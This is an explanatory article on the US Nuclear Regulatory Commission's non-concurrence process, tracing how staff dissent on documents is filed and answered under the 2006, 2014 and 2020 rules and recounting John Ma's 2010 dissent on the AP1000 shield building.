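# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence process

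## How NRC documents are approved and how staff can object

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power and the use of radioactive materials. Its non-concurrence process lets an employee who helped write or review a document file a formal disagreement before an official signs it. Managers must consider the disagreement and the agency keeps the record, but the official may still sign. The process has existed in one agency-wide form since November 2006. It has some relevance outside nuclear power because AI developers now write comparable findings that a model's risks or safeguards meet the developer's own standard.

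### What the NRC decides, and in which documents

The NRC licenses nuclear reactors, approves changes to those licenses, inspects the plants and writes the safety rules. "NRC" can refer to either the Commission or its staff. The Commission is a panel of up to five members, appointed by the President, that votes on policy. The staff does nearly everything else, under an Executive Director for Operations (EDO) who reports to the Commission. The staff also has to help the companies it regulates. *OEDO Procedure-0235*, an internal instruction from the EDO's office, treats explaining the licensing process and the acceptance criteria to applicants as part of the agency's mission.

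The NRC issues its decisions as documents. The most technical of these is the safety evaluation, which gives the staff's reasons for approving or refusing a request. Often the request is for a license amendment, a change to the conditions under which a plant may run. The NRC's *NRR Office Instruction LIC-101* lists the aims of these reviews, which include maintaining public health and safety and finishing the reviews faster. A reactor vendor or a group of plant owners can also submit a "topical report" on a single subject, such as a method of analysis, for the staff to evaluate. Under the NRC's *NRR Office Instruction LIC-500*, the staff first write a draft evaluation with "holes" and send their questions to the report's sponsor, then write a full draft, then the final version.

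The NRC informs companies of its decisions by letter. Safety evaluations are normally enclosed with a letter, but a letter can also contain a decision itself, such as the staff's interpretation of a regulation. Inspection reports record what NRC inspectors found at a plant and whether the company violated any requirements.

Questions that the staff cannot settle alone go up to the Commission in what the agency calls SECY papers, after the Office of the Secretary, which handles them. The NRC's *Correspondence Management* (2011), a directive and handbook on how to prepare agency documents, describes four types:

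- An affirmation paper presents a major policy matter, such as a final rule. The Commissioners vote in writing and then affirm their votes in a public session.
- A notation paper also needs a written vote, but no public session.
- An information paper tells the Commission about something significant and asks for no action.
- A Commission meeting paper puts a major issue before the Commissioners to debate and vote on at a meeting, which is usually public.

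The EDO signs SECY papers from offices under the EDO. The handbook calls for papers of five pages or fewer, including a summary of "any dissenting views, as appropriate". A Commissioner who had no part in the drafting may first learn from that summary that the staff disagreed.

### The concurrence chain

Suppose a company wants to keep a reactor running for up to 14 days, instead of 3, while it repairs one of the plant's emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the grid fails. The license sets the 3-day limit, so the company needs an amendment and the NRC staff have to write a safety evaluation. The case and the exact set of people involved are invented, but the rules are the general ones in the 2011 handbook.

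A project manager in the NRC's reactor office, called the originator, puts the evaluation together. An electrical engineer writes the part on whether the remaining power supplies are good enough for 14 days. A risk analyst writes the part on how much the longer repair time raises the chance of damage to the reactor core. To save time, the originator sends the draft to all the relevant offices at once, and then resolves any conflicting changes. Each contributing office must then agree to the final version. The NRC's *Correspondence Management* (2005) already required this agreement before the non-concurrence process existed.

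The staff and managers who must record their agreement before anyone signs make up the concurrence chain. For the diesel generator evaluation it might look like this:

| Person in the chain | What that person answers for |
| --- | --- |
| Project manager (originator) | The evaluation responds to the company's request, is accurate and has gone through the chain properly |
| Electrical engineer | The analysis of the remaining power supplies |
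| Risk analyst | The estimate of the added risk |
| The engineer's and the analyst's branch chiefs | The same technical content, on behalf of their branches |
| Lawyer from the Office of the General Counsel | Legal issues and the reading of the regulations |
| The project manager's branch chief (document signer) | The content of the whole document |

Each person who concurs on a document initials and dates a block in a grid on its concurrence page. This page is a duplicate of the document's last page and stays with the official record copy.

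Under the NRC handbook, people should initial a document to show concurrence only when they agree that the technical content in their own area is accurate, that the document's overall approach is appropriate, and that the document is consistent with NRC programs and policies in their area. The second condition is the most demanding because it isn't limited to the reviewer's own area. If the electrical engineer is satisfied with every number in her section but thinks the evaluation should have considered a storm that knocks out the grid for a week, then under a literal reading of the rule she should not concur. Reviewers should also refrain from editorial changes unrelated to technical accuracy, so disliking the wording is no reason to hold up a document.

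The NRC replaced the handbook with a set of separate procedures in December 2016, according to its *Correspondence Management* of that date. In its current directive on non-concurrence, the NRC (2020) repeated the handbook's conditions for concurring almost word for word to describe an employee who objected at first but now concurs.

The General Counsel's office must concur in a document only if it involves legal issues, interprets a regulation, or is a SECY paper. Every SECY paper then carries a statement that the office has no legal objection. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, recommends in its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) that technical staff and lawyers work together early on the documents that most need legal expertise, presumably because legal problems are harder to fix once a draft is nearly finished.

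The document signer acts last, and the signer's rank depends on the document. Branch chiefs and division directors sign routine letters, while the Chairman signs replies to members of Congress who wrote to the Chairman or the Commission. Concurrences inform the signer, and each specialist who concurs helps vouch for the document, but the signer, whatever their rank, remains responsible for its content.

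Since 2020 the directive has stated explicitly that employees have the right not to concur, which they can exercise in two ways. The interim directive that the NRC (2006) issued when the process began illustrates both with a fictional employee, A. Jones. In the first, Jones writes "Non-Concur" in the concurrence block, with initials and a date, and the entry stays in the official record copy. In the second, Jones writes "Remove" without initialing the block, and staff delete the whole block from the record copy, so the file shows no sign that Jones was ever in the concurrence chain. The NRC does not count this removal as a non-concurrence and does not have to give Jones a formal answer.

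### Four ways to disagree

Non-concurrence is one of four routes the NRC offers staff who think a document or decision is wrong. The NRC's short staff guide, *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, lists them from least to most formal.

**Informal discussion** is the first step. The agency expects employees to discuss differing views with their supervisors routinely, and expects this to settle most issues. Under the 2020 directive, employees must normally do this before filing a non-concurrence.

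The **Open Door Policy** lets any employee ask to meet with any NRC manager, including a Commissioner or the Chairman, about any work-related concern. The concern need not involve a document, and the employee need not have worked on the matter. The NRC's revised directive, *Open Door Policy* (2015), presents the policy as a complement to the two formal routes.

A non-concurrence is a formal disagreement with a document that is still in the concurrence chain. Normally, only an employee with a role in writing or reviewing the document can file one.

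**A differing professional opinion (DPO)** challenges a position that the agency has already established. Employees and contractors can both file one, but contractors cannot use the non-concurrence process.

Which of the two formal routes an employee can use depends on whether the document has been signed. While the diesel generator evaluation is still circulating for initials, the electrical engineer can file a non-concurrence. Once the branch chief has signed and the amendment is out, she needs to file a differing professional opinion (DPO), and she may do so on the same grounds even if she has already lost a non-concurrence. A colleague in another branch who has heard about the evaluation but isn't working on it is in a weaker position before the signature than after it. Until then, he can talk to the people involved or use the open door policy. The 2020 directive also lets him ask to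 use the non-concurrence process, but managers decide whether he may.

The Open Door Policy, non-concurrences and DPOs make up the NRC's Differing Views Program. The Office of the Chief Human Capital Officer manages the Open Door Policy, and the Office of Enforcement manages the other two. For fiscal year 2010 the whole program had a budget of $3,000, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), and the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees supported the two formal routes, non-concurrences and DPOs.

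### Why the agency set up a single process in 2006

Before November 2006, NRC offices had their own procedures for handling an employee's refusal to initial a document. That must have been awkward when a document went through more than one office. If the risk analyst and the electrical engineer in the diesel generator case worked in different offices, they could have raised the same objection to the same page and come under different rules.

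On 29 November 2006 the EDO issued a draft of Management Directive 10.158, "NRC Non-Concurrence Process", as interim policy. Under the accompanying announcement, staff were to follow it instead of any office-level procedures. The directive was meant to promote discussion of differing views on documents in concurrence, let people who had a role in creating or reviewing those documents non-concur, and provide "a uniform approach to processing non-concurrences". It covered every document in concurrence, including those that several offices had to agree on. One standard form, Form 757, would hold both the objection and the agency's answer.

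The draft also cited an instruction dated 30 June 2006, five months earlier, that staff papers for the Commission should include any significant differing opinions that arose during their preparation. The directive required staff to send the Commission records of every non-concurrence with the paper, at least as background material, even if the employee had withdrawn it. The official who signed the paper decided whether it mentioned the dissent.

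The agency's other documents were slow to reflect the new process. Five years later, the glossary of the 2011 correspondence handbook still defined non-concurrence simply as refusing to initial a document, and referred readers to the directive on DPOs. Its list of related directives did not include Directive 10.158.

The 2006 directive was also still a draft. The agency had planned an interim period of about a year to see how the process worked before finalizing the text. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, managers then extended the period to gather more experience, and by October 2010 the target for a final version was June 2013. The agency missed that target too, and Mark Satorius, then the EDO, approved the final directive on 14 March 2014, more than seven years after the draft. The NRC (2014) based the final version on lessons from the interim period, employee feedback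 and the Inspector General's recommendations. Non-concurrences filed in 2010 or 2013 therefore fell under the 2006 draft, while the cases from 2025 and 2026 fall under the version the agency issued in November 2020.

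## The non-concurrence process step by step

The NRC's November 2020 directive and handbook appear to be the latest public rules on non-concurrence, but the agency revised the whole Differing Views Program in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now ranks each dissent by safety significance on arrival, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and has the assigned staff work on nothing else until they finish. The deadlines are also much shorter. Nuclear News reported no change to Form 757 or to who answers a dissent, so the 2020 steps probably still apply, with these additions.

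Filing a non-concurrence normally delays the signing of a document until a senior manager has considered the objection, but the manager may reject it entirely, and the document can then go out unchanged. The dissenter still has to do any work on the document that a supervisor assigns.

### Who may file, and on which documents

Employees can non-concur on almost any document in the concurrence chain, including those about administration and office support. The main exceptions are issues subject to collective bargaining and personnel matters such as promotions, disciplinary actions and security clearances. Allegations of fraud, misconduct or retaliation are also outside the process, because the Office of the Inspector General handles them.

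Most employees are eligible, but the process excludes commissioners, contractors, members of certain boards and advisory committees, and employees in some confidential or policymaking posts. The document must already be in formal concurrence, and the employee must be its author, be on its concurrence chain, or be assigned to contribute to it or review it. In the diesel generator case, the project manager, the electrical engineer and the risk analyst would all qualify.

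The lawyer in the chain would usually qualify too. But if a local group challenged the license amendment before a licensing board, a lawyer defending the agency there could not non-concur on a document about the disputed points that the agency was preparing for the hearing. Another agency lawyer who was reviewing the safety evaluation and had no part in the defense could still non-concur on the evaluation.

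The 2014 version also allowed filings from employees whose normal duties would include reviewing the document, such as someone filling in for an absent colleague. The 2020 version has no such category, so these employees need permission to file unless a manager has assigned them the review. Managers can grant permission if the employee has specific information that would improve the decision and using the process would be in the agency's interest. The document signer can also invite an employee who has objected informally to file a non-concurrence, if that seems more efficient than dealing with the objection after the decision.

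### Informal discussion comes first

Before filing, the electrical engineer must try to settle the matter by talking. The 2014 version listed no exceptions to this requirement, but the 2020 version allows for "extenuating circumstances", which it does not define. The people responsible for the document must also look for solutions to objections that might otherwise become non-concurrences. Informal talks can continue after she files.

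She also cannot file until a formal document package goes out for concurrence. If she notices in March that the draft ignores week-long storms, and the package circulates in June, she can only raise the problem informally for those three months. The wait makes some sense, because drafts change and the problem may disappear, but it means that a formal dissent always arrives when the people in charge of the document are trying to finish it. In the 2006 and 2014 versions, the NRC told managers to recognize that a request to review or concur is sometimes an employee's first chance to formulate an objection clearly.

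Once an employee decides to file a non-concurrence, she should immediately notify her supervisor and the document signer. She then normally has five business days to submit Form 757. She can write it during working hours, and she and her supervisor agree on how much time is reasonable.

### Section A: the dissent

Form 757 has a cover page and three main sections. In Section A, the dissenter gives the reasons for the objection, its potential effect on the NRC's mission and any proposed alternatives.

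The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* (2019), an edition of Form 757 that predates the current directive, recommends describing the effect on the mission in terms of the agency's strategic plan. The employee might argue, for example, that the document increases the risk of a significant release of radioactive material. The employee can instead argue that the agency is departing from its Principles of Good Regulation, which are independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability, and that this could affect its work.

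The electrical engineer might write that a 14-day repair could overlap with a week-long loss of the grid, and that the evaluation does not show that the remaining power supplies would last. As an alternative, she might propose that the company bring in a portable generator before starting any repair longer than 3 days.

She should be brief and refer to colleagues by title or office instead of name. The NRC wants names left out to avoid a "chilling effect", its term for a reasonable perception that managers are suppressing, discouraging or punishing dissent. The risk analyst can add his name to her form if he objects for the same reasons, but he needs to file his own if his reasons or proposed alternatives are different.

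Section A also has two boxes to check. One indicates whether the dissenter wants managers to consider releasing the form to the public, and the other indicates whether she wants a written evaluation. If she doesn't ask for an evaluation, managers must still read and consider her objection and sign to confirm that they did, but they do not have to explain their decision in writing.

### Screening and rapid resolution

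Section A goes first to the Differing Views Program manager, who checks whether the employee is eligible. If so, the case gets a tracking number and an entry on an internal website. If not, the program manager must explain why in writing and, where possible, suggest another option, such as the Open Door Policy. The employee can appeal to the Director of the Office of Enforcement. If a form contains allegations of misconduct, the program manager forwards them to the Inspector General and asks the employee to revise the form before screening continues.

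During screening the program manager may also try "rapid resolution", which the NRC introduced in the 2020 version. This usually means a meeting between the dissenter and the senior executive who would otherwise decide the case. Lawyers, technical staff or the Director of the Office of Enforcement may attend. If the dissenter and the executive agree on what to do, and the dissenter withdraws the non-concurrence, the case closes. Otherwise it continues through the formal process.

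This can save a lot of work. If the executive in the diesel generator case agreed to require the portable generator, there would be little point in writing a long evaluation. But it also puts an employee in a room with a much more senior person before anyone has written an answer. Only the dissenter can withdraw the case, which gives her some protection, though how much depends on whether she feels free to refuse.

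The NRC has detailed instructions for the paperwork when an employee stops a case already under review, but none specific to a withdrawal during screening, so it is also less clear what record remains of those cases. Its general rule is that staff must keep "all NCP forms", which seems to include forms from cases withdrawn during screening.

### Section B: the supervisor's comments

The dissenter's immediate supervisor acts next. If the dissenter wants a written evaluation, the supervisor must complete Section B, although under the instructions on the 2019 form the entry can be "no comments". If the dissenter doesn't want one, the supervisor must still read the dissent and share his or her views with the document signer. The supervisor signs the form in both cases.

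Section B is most useful when the dissenter and the document signer work in different parts of the agency. In the diesel generator case, the signer is the project manager's branch chief, who may not know much about emergency power. The engineer's own branch chief knows the subject and can say whether the storm problem is serious. A supervisor who agrees with the dissent can also non-concur and give the reasons in Section B, without filing a separate form.

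The supervisor then sends the form to the document signer, the executive who will decide the case, the program manager and everyone else in the concurrence chain. The engineer's colleagues can therefore read her objection before anyone has answered it.

### The approver and the coordinator

An executive called the non-concurrence process (NCP) approver decides the case. This is normally the first manager above the document signer, in the same line of management, who belongs to the Senior Executive Service, the federal government's corps of top career managers. If that person is also the dissenter's immediate supervisor, the next senior executive up takes the role. The document signer adds the approver to the concurrence chain, so the approver has to concur on the document as well as decide on the dissent.

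The approver names an NCP coordinator to gather views and draft the agency's answer. The coordinator should act neutrally and understand the subject well enough to organize a meaningful response. He or she must at least consider what the dissenter and the supervisor have written, and should consult the others in the chain. The coordinator also keeps the dissenter informed about progress. Approvers may act as their own coordinators.

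The dissenter should take part in further discussions when the coordinator thinks this would help. She can explain her objection in detail to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of technical experts who advise the Commission. She can do this even at a public meeting, as long as she coordinates with her managers first. Staff and managers should make clear to the committee that the objection is the view of one or more employees and that management has not reached a final decision. If she leaves the NRC before the case is over, the review continues based on what she wrote in the form.

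### The summary of issues

Before evaluating the dissent, the coordinator writes a short summary of the issues and sends it to the dissenter, who returns it with corrections. The coordinator enters the version they agree on in Section C of the form, with the date of the agreement. If the dissenter later thinks of an issue that isn't in the summary, she has to raise it informally or start another non-concurrence.

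A dissenter probably has the most to lose by not paying attention at this step, because the summary determines what the agency has to answer. If the coordinator condenses the engineer's objection to "the evaluation does not discuss severe storms", the staff could answer it by adding a paragraph about storms. If the summary reads "the evaluation does not show that the plant could keep its core cool during a week without the grid while one generator is out of service", a proper answer needs an analysis of the remaining generators and their fuel. The engineer may have meant the second, but someone skimming several pages of Section A could easily take it to mean the first.

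Agreeing on the summary in advance also helps the coordinator, because the dissenter can't complain later that the answer missed a point she never asked to include. The 2020 version has no procedure for when the two cannot agree on the wording.

### Section C and recirculation

The coordinator then completes Section C, which covers the evaluation of the dissent, any changes to the document and the reasons for the agency's position. An independent reader should be able to understand the agency's decision from it. If the staff did not change the document, Section C should explain why. The NRC treats Sections A and B as the personal views of the people who wrote them, and only Section C as its official position.

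Meanwhile, the approver can suspend the concurrence process until there is a proposed answer or let it continue in parallel. Suspension makes more sense when the objection concerns many of the reviewers. In the diesel generator case, the storm problem affects the risk analyst's numbers as well as the engineer's part, so it would be odd for the analyst to keep working on the old assumptions.

Whichever option the approver chooses, the whole package, with Sections A, B and C completed, must go back to everyone in the chain. People who have already concurred don't have to do so again unless the document has changed substantively, but they may withdraw their concurrence and ask for more discussion. The risk analyst, for example, can do this if he initialed the evaluation before he knew about the storm problem.

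Recirculating the document can lead other reviewers to join a dissent. An executive can easily overrule the engineer's objection alone. Overruling it becomes harder if the risk analyst and his branch chief read the exchange and withdraw their concurrence, because the document then lacks support from the people who know most about the risk estimate.

The 2006 interim directive was weaker on this point. It let the manager in charge of a document continue with concurrence if the objection seemed to be of limited interest to the other reviewers (NRC, 2006). When reviewers were all reviewing the document at the same time, the manager then had to send it back to them only if the non-concurrence led to substantive changes. Someone who had concurred early might never have learned about a dissent that managers rejected. In 2014, the NRC required the document to go back to the whole concurrence chain,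 and the 2020 version kept that requirement.

### The decision and the signature

The approver reviews the form and the other relevant information, then makes a final decision on both the document and the dissent. He or she may talk to the dissenter first, send Section C back to the coordinator, or ask for changes to the document. The approver's signature on the form confirms that he or she considered the non-concurrence.

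In 2014 the NRC let approvers show the dissenter the draft evaluation before the process ended, but stated that a written response was not part of the process. The 2020 version has no step for a rebuttal either. If the staff have changed the document, the dissenter should see the revised version before the coordinator fills in the outcome on the cover page. The dissenter can then concur, continue to non-concur, or record that they agree with some of the changes but still non-concur.

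After the approver signs Section C, the document signer can issue the document. If the signer is an office director, a regional administrator or the EDO, he or she must also review the form, and may return the document for more work instead of signing. If the answer to the dissent includes a promise of later action, such as a study of storms at other plants, the approver is responsible for making sure it happens and should tell the dissenter when it has.

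In "rare" circumstances, the signer may sign before the non-concurrence is complete, after coordinating with the Director of the Office of Enforcement. The NRC does not define "rare", and "coordinate" does not clearly mean that the Director must approve. Still, having to involve an official from another office makes it harder to sign early just because a deadline is close.

The exception has changed with each version. The 2006 rule required the review to be complete "in all cases" before the document went out. In 2014 a signer could go ahead for a "compelling reason", with no stated duty to consult anyone. The 2020 rule is therefore tighter than the 2014 rule but looser than the 2006 rule.

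### What remains on the record

The official record of a document does not always show that someone objected to it. It depends on how the dissent ended:

| What the employee does | What the document's official record shows | What happens to Form 757 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continues to non-concur | The non-concurrence, in the same way as a concurrence | Staff keep it with the document |
| Files, but later concurs | An ordinary concurrence | Staff keep it with the document, with the outcome "concurred" |
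| Files, but later discontinues the process | An ordinary concurrence, or no entry if the employee asks for removal | Staff keep it for internal use only |
| Asks for removal from concurrence without filing | No entry | No form exists |

The text of the document might not mention the non-concurrence, even if the employee maintains it. The signer decides whether to include it in coordination with the approver, with some exceptions for documents published for comment.

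The second row is the most surprising. If the staff add the portable generator to the amendment's conditions and the engineer then concurs, the issued evaluation doesn't show that anyone objected. The form stays in the agency's files, so a later reviewer who knows to look for it can find out why the condition is there. But anyone judging the process from the concurrence pages of issued documents would miss many of the cases where it changed something, and would mostly see those where the employee remained unsatisfied.

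An employee may also discontinue the process at any time before it is complete and the document goes out. Managers can still look into the issue, but the process no longer requires them to. The latest version of the form goes back to the concurrence chain, so colleagues will know about the dissent even though the concurrence page no longer shows it. In 2006 the NRC called this "withdrawing" a non-concurrence. Since 2020 it has used "withdrawing" for cases that end before the review and "discontinuing" for cases already accepted for review. A case can also end because the agency withdraws the document.

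Removal from concurrence leaves the smallest written record, because it does not count as a non-concurrence and produces no Form 757. If the engineer only asks for removal, her supervisor must tell the signer and the rest of the chain about any differing view behind the request before the document goes out, but could do so in conversation. The supervisor must also make sure the remaining chain still suits the subject, which in this case presumably means finding another electrical engineer to concur. Managers may not remove her to stop her from filing a non-concurrence.

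The duty to pass on the objection has grown. In 2006 the manager in charge of the document had to report only "important concerns", and only to the signer. In 2014 the supervisor had to tell the others in the chain as well, and since 2020 the duty has applied to any differing view that led to the request. Removal may still suit an employee who does not want a dispute, or who merely feels unable to vouch for the document, but an employee who believes the document is unsafe gives up nearly everything the formal process offers by choosing it.

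### Who answers the dissent

The biggest change between the three versions is in who answers the dissent:

| Version | Who drafts the answer | Who normally makes the final decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | The document sponsor, meaning the manager or team leader who controls changes to the document | The document signer |
| 2014 | An NCP coordinator whom the approver chooses | The document signer, acting as NCP approver |
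| 2020 | An NCP coordinator whom the approver chooses | The senior executive above the document signer, acting as NCP approver |

Under the NRC's 2006 rules, a document's sponsor drafted the response to a colleague's non-concurrence. The sponsor had originated the document and was responsible for its schedule, so even a fair-minded sponsor would find it hard to conclude that months of work needed redoing. The document's signer reviewed the response, but would often have followed the document's progress and been expecting to sign it.

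The 2014 version moved the drafting to a coordinator, who was supposed to be neutral. But the approver, who ruled on the objection, was still normally the person about to sign the document. The 2020 version moved that decision up a level. It drew in part on a project to improve the Differing Views Program. According to the project's final report, the NRC turned a set of concerns and suggestions into draft recommendations, had the people most familiar with the two formal routes vet them, and then sent them to senior management for comment.

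The effect of the 2020 change depends on the signer's rank. Suppose the branch chief who signs the diesel generator evaluation is not a senior executive, and the division director is the next senior executive up. The division director would then have made the final decision under all three versions, because dissents already went to a senior executive in 2006 and 2014 if the signer was not one. For this document, the main gain in independence came in 2014, when the sponsor stopped drafting the answer.

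If the division director signed the letter instead, the 2006 and 2014 rules would normally have left the decision on the engineer's objection to the director. The main exception in 2014 was for a director who was also the engineer's immediate supervisor. Since 2020, the executive above the director has made the decision. The 2020 change therefore matters most for documents that senior executives sign, which are often the more important ones.

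This independence is still limited. The approver is the signer's superior, may be under pressure to meet the same schedule, and must concur on the document. The approver also chooses the coordinator, who may come from the same organization. In 2014 the NRC noted that the coordinator might need to come from a different organization, and that approvers might seek expertise from outside the agency on highly complex issues. The 2020 handbook omits both points, though the NRC may have moved them to its separate best-practices guide.

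The rule also works differently when the EDO signs a document. The approver is then normally the director of the office that prepared it, or a deputy EDO if the EDO prefers. Both rank below the EDO, so the person answering the dissent is subordinate to the person who wants to sign, and may also run the office whose work the dissenter is criticizing.

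## The AP1000 shield building, 2010

John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the NRC, was the lead reviewer for the shield building of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. In September 2010 he refused to concur on the building's safety evaluation. He argued that about 60% of its wall was brittle and could break suddenly in an earthquake or an impact. His colleagues agreed that this kind of wall had failed a test in a brittle way, but calculated that the loads on it would stay far below its strength.

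Ma's branch issued its evaluation on 27 September, and his dissent is dated the same day. His branch chief and two other engineers replied on 17 October, and Ma wrote a rebuttal. Thomas Bergman, director of the engineering division, then gave the agency's answer because the 2006 draft rules still applied and he was the document's sponsor. By 3 December the NRC had a public version of the whole exchange, without the details that Westinghouse considered proprietary.

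### What the shield building does

The AP1000 is a pressurized water reactor of about 1,100 megawatts. The NRC first certified the design in 2006, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC*. In certification, the agency approves a standard design once, by rule, so companies wanting to build it only have to settle questions about their own sites. Westinghouse later asked the NRC to approve an amended design, and the staff were reviewing the shield building as part of that request.

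The reactor sits inside a steel containment vessel, and the shield building is the thick cylinder around that vessel. It protects the vessel from objects that a tornado might throw, such as a car. Its roof holds a tank of 6.7 million pounds (about 3,000 metric tons) of water. In an accident, the water flows by gravity over the hot steel. Air enters through inlets near the top of the wall, flows past the vessel and leaves through an opening in the roof, carrying away heat without pumps.

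If the wall collapsed, the plant could lose its shielding and this cooling system at the same time. Ma (2010) therefore argued in *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package* that the building mattered more to safety than other reactors' shield buildings, and that the NRC should not hold it to a lower standard.

Most of the wall consists of steel-concrete modules. Each module has two steel faceplates with concrete between them, and steel tie bars run through the concrete from one plate to the other. The plates replace the steel bars that would run along the wall in ordinary reinforced concrete, while the tie bars hold the module together and resist cracks through it. According to Ma, nobody had designed or built a wall like this in the United States before, and no design code covered it.

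The staff had already forced a major redesign. After they raised concerns in a letter of 15 October 2009, Westinghouse changed the roof, the ring that supports it, the air inlets, the connections to ordinary concrete walls and the modules. By September 2010 the reviewers, including Ma, had accepted the whole redesign except for one type of module.

### Ductile and brittle modules

A ductile structure bends a long way before it breaks, like a paper clip. A brittle structure breaks with little or no bending, like chalk. Engineers often measure the difference with the displacement ductility ratio:

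*ductility ratio = displacement at failure ÷ displacement when the steel starts to yield*

Steel yields when it begins to stretch permanently. If a section of wall starts to yield after moving 1 inch and fails after moving 3 inches, its ductility ratio is 3.

The ratio matters because a building has to absorb the energy that an earthquake or impact puts into it. The energy a section can absorb is the area under its load-displacement curve. If the load rises steadily until the steel yields and then stays level, a section with a ratio of 3 would absorb five times as much energy before failing as an equally strong section that fails as soon as it yields.

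Westinghouse proposed tests to prove its modules, and the NRC agreed to the tests and to the pass mark, a ductility ratio of 3. The most important test was for out-of-plane shear, which comes from a force at right angles to the wall's surface, such as the impact of an object hitting it. In-plane shear comes from a force along the wall that pushes a rectangular section into a parallelogram.

| | Module 1 | Module 2 |
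| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the wall | About 40% | About 60% |
| Location | Near the foundation, near connections to other structures, and around the air inlets | The rest of the cylinder, where Westinghouse expected lower loads |
| Distance between tie bars | About one sixth of the wall's thickness | About half of the wall's thickness |
| Out-of-plane shear test | Passed, with ductile behavior | Failed in a brittle manner before the test was complete |

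Outside the air inlet region, the two modules have the same steel plates and overall thickness, so they differ mainly in the number of tie bars.

Module 2 did better in some other tests. In the in-plane test, the equipment reached its limit before the module failed, so the test could not establish how ductile the module was. Westinghouse instead used data from Japanese tests on similar structures. Repeated loading below the yield point did not weaken the module. In out-of-plane tests where the load was farther from the support, it bent instead of breaking suddenly. Still, the staff acknowledged that Module 2 had not met the ductility criteria Westinghouse had proposed.

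Instead of redesigning the module, Westinghouse argued on 3 September 2010 that this part of the wall did not need to be ductile because the stresses there were low. The staff accepted the argument in the evaluation they issued 24 days later. Ma objected that this departed from what the two sides had agreed. His objection was reasonable, because a test requirement means little if a module can fail the test and stay in the design. But an applicant can change its case for a design's safety, so the new argument still had to be judged on its merits.

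### Would a brittle wall matter?

Ma's main objection was that the wall needed ductility as well as strength. If an earthquake pushes a ductile wall beyond its strength, the wall deforms and can remain standing, whereas a brittle wall fails. He made the same argument about impacts. A missile might punch a hole in a ductile wall, but the surrounding wall would take over the load. With Module 2, he wrote, the energy could shatter the wall "as it does to a glass cup".

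Ma also doubted that the wall was as strong as the staff thought. Westinghouse had calculated in-plane stresses of up to about 600 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 680. He wanted to add the out-of-plane shear, because an earthquake would load a cylinder in both directions at once.

Bergman's answer and the staff response relied mostly on calculations of how the building would behave:

- In the "safe shutdown earthquake", the strongest one that the plant must be designed for, the building would stay elastic. It would spring back without permanent damage, so its ductility would not come into play.
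- In a stronger earthquake that the staff used to check the margin, steel would start to yield in a few places, but the strains would still be small.
- Objects thrown by a tornado would produce out-of-plane loads well below those needed to cause permanent deformation.
- In a "pushover" analysis, in which engineers push a computer model sideways with a steadily growing load, the loads on Module 2 stayed well below its strength even at about three times the design earthquake.

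In the pushover analysis, the steel yielded first in the Module 1 areas. Westinghouse compared these areas to a fuse, saying they would deform and absorb energy before the load on the brittle areas became dangerous. Ma replied that engineers had developed this approach for frames, where they can choose which beams or joints will give way first. The shield building is a continuous shell without beams or joints, and he thought it could fail in several ways that the fuse argument didn't cover.

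The staff had a good answer to Ma's point about adding stresses. The highest in-plane and out-of-plane stresses would occur about a quarter of the way around the cylinder from each other, so adding them would overstate the load at any one place. The staff also pointed out that the in-plane figures Ma used came from areas near the connections, where Westinghouse had not used Module 2.

The staff also rejected a graph in which Ma compared Module 2 with a reinforced concrete specimen that looked much stronger and tougher. The concrete specimen had more shear reinforcement and was tested under compression, which increases concrete's shear strength. After correcting for both differences, the staff calculated that the two would have had about the same strength. This correction weakens the strength comparison but does not resolve Module 2's lack of ductility.

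A large margin and a ductile wall both protect against surprises. The margin helps if the load is larger than expected, as long as the calculated stresses are roughly right. Ductility also helps if the calculations are wrong, for example because loads combine in a way that nobody modeled. The staff's answer was therefore reassuring only if the models were sound, and Ma did not trust them.

### Did the concrete code require ductility?

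ACI 349 is the American Concrete Institute's code for safety-related concrete structures at nuclear plants. The NRC endorses it in guidance as an acceptable basis for design. Ma thought Westinghouse could have complied with the code either by following its prescribed design methods or by testing, and that Module 2 did not comply by either route.

The prescribed methods aim to make a member stronger in shear than in bending. Reinforced concrete tends to fail suddenly in shear but gradually in bending, so a member with extra shear strength will bend first when overloaded. For impacts, Ma read the code as requiring shear strength at least 20% higher than bending strength. He calculated that this would require tie bars about 8 inches apart, much closer than in Module 2.

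The testing option comes from ACI 318, the institute's general building code. It allows an unusual structure if tests and analysis show that it is at least as strong and tough as comparable reinforced concrete. Westinghouse had chosen this option, and Module 2 had then failed in a brittle way.

The staff read the code differently. Designers of ordinary buildings often reduce the earthquake load because they expect yielding steel to absorb part of the energy. That reduction is valid only if the building is ductile. Westinghouse had not reduced the load, so the staff saw no reason to apply the same requirement. They added that the ductility rules in ACI 349 were mainly for frames, that even frames do not need to be ductile everywhere, and that the code has a separate provision for walls that resist impacts without bending first.

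Bergman also pointed out that ACI 349 is not a legal requirement, so Westinghouse could depart from it if it showed an acceptable level of safety in another way. In his view, Westinghouse had done this with a combination of the code's formulas, test data and analysis.

Ma wrote that two NRC consultants had recommended using Module 1 for the whole wall or replacing Module 2 with something that met the ductility criteria. The staff wrote that two NRC consultants could not find a reason in the codes to require ductility in Module 2 for out-of-plane earthquake loads. It isn't clear whether these were the same two people, but the statements are compatible, because an engineer can recommend something without thinking the code requires it.

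That seems to have been the position of Frank Vecchio, a consultant whose July 2010 note is in the package. He acknowledged that the relevant chapter of the code was mainly about frames and did not directly cover a shell like the shield building. But he thought its underlying principle still applied, that the structure should fail in a ductile way if the loads are much larger than anticipated. Vecchio wrote this before Westinghouse submitted its September argument. The staff also found that his reasoning left out forces that would make the faceplates yield earlier, possibly before the concrete failed in shear.

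### Could the reviewers trust the models?

Westinghouse analyzed the building with commercial general-purpose software. Ma thought the results were "approximations at the best". The building has an irregular shape and uneven stiffness, and the connections between the steel-concrete modules and the ordinary concrete were new and untested. Ma was especially worried about torsion, the twisting of the building in an earthquake, because engineers predict it poorly and it has contributed to many collapses. He wanted software developed for this type of wall.

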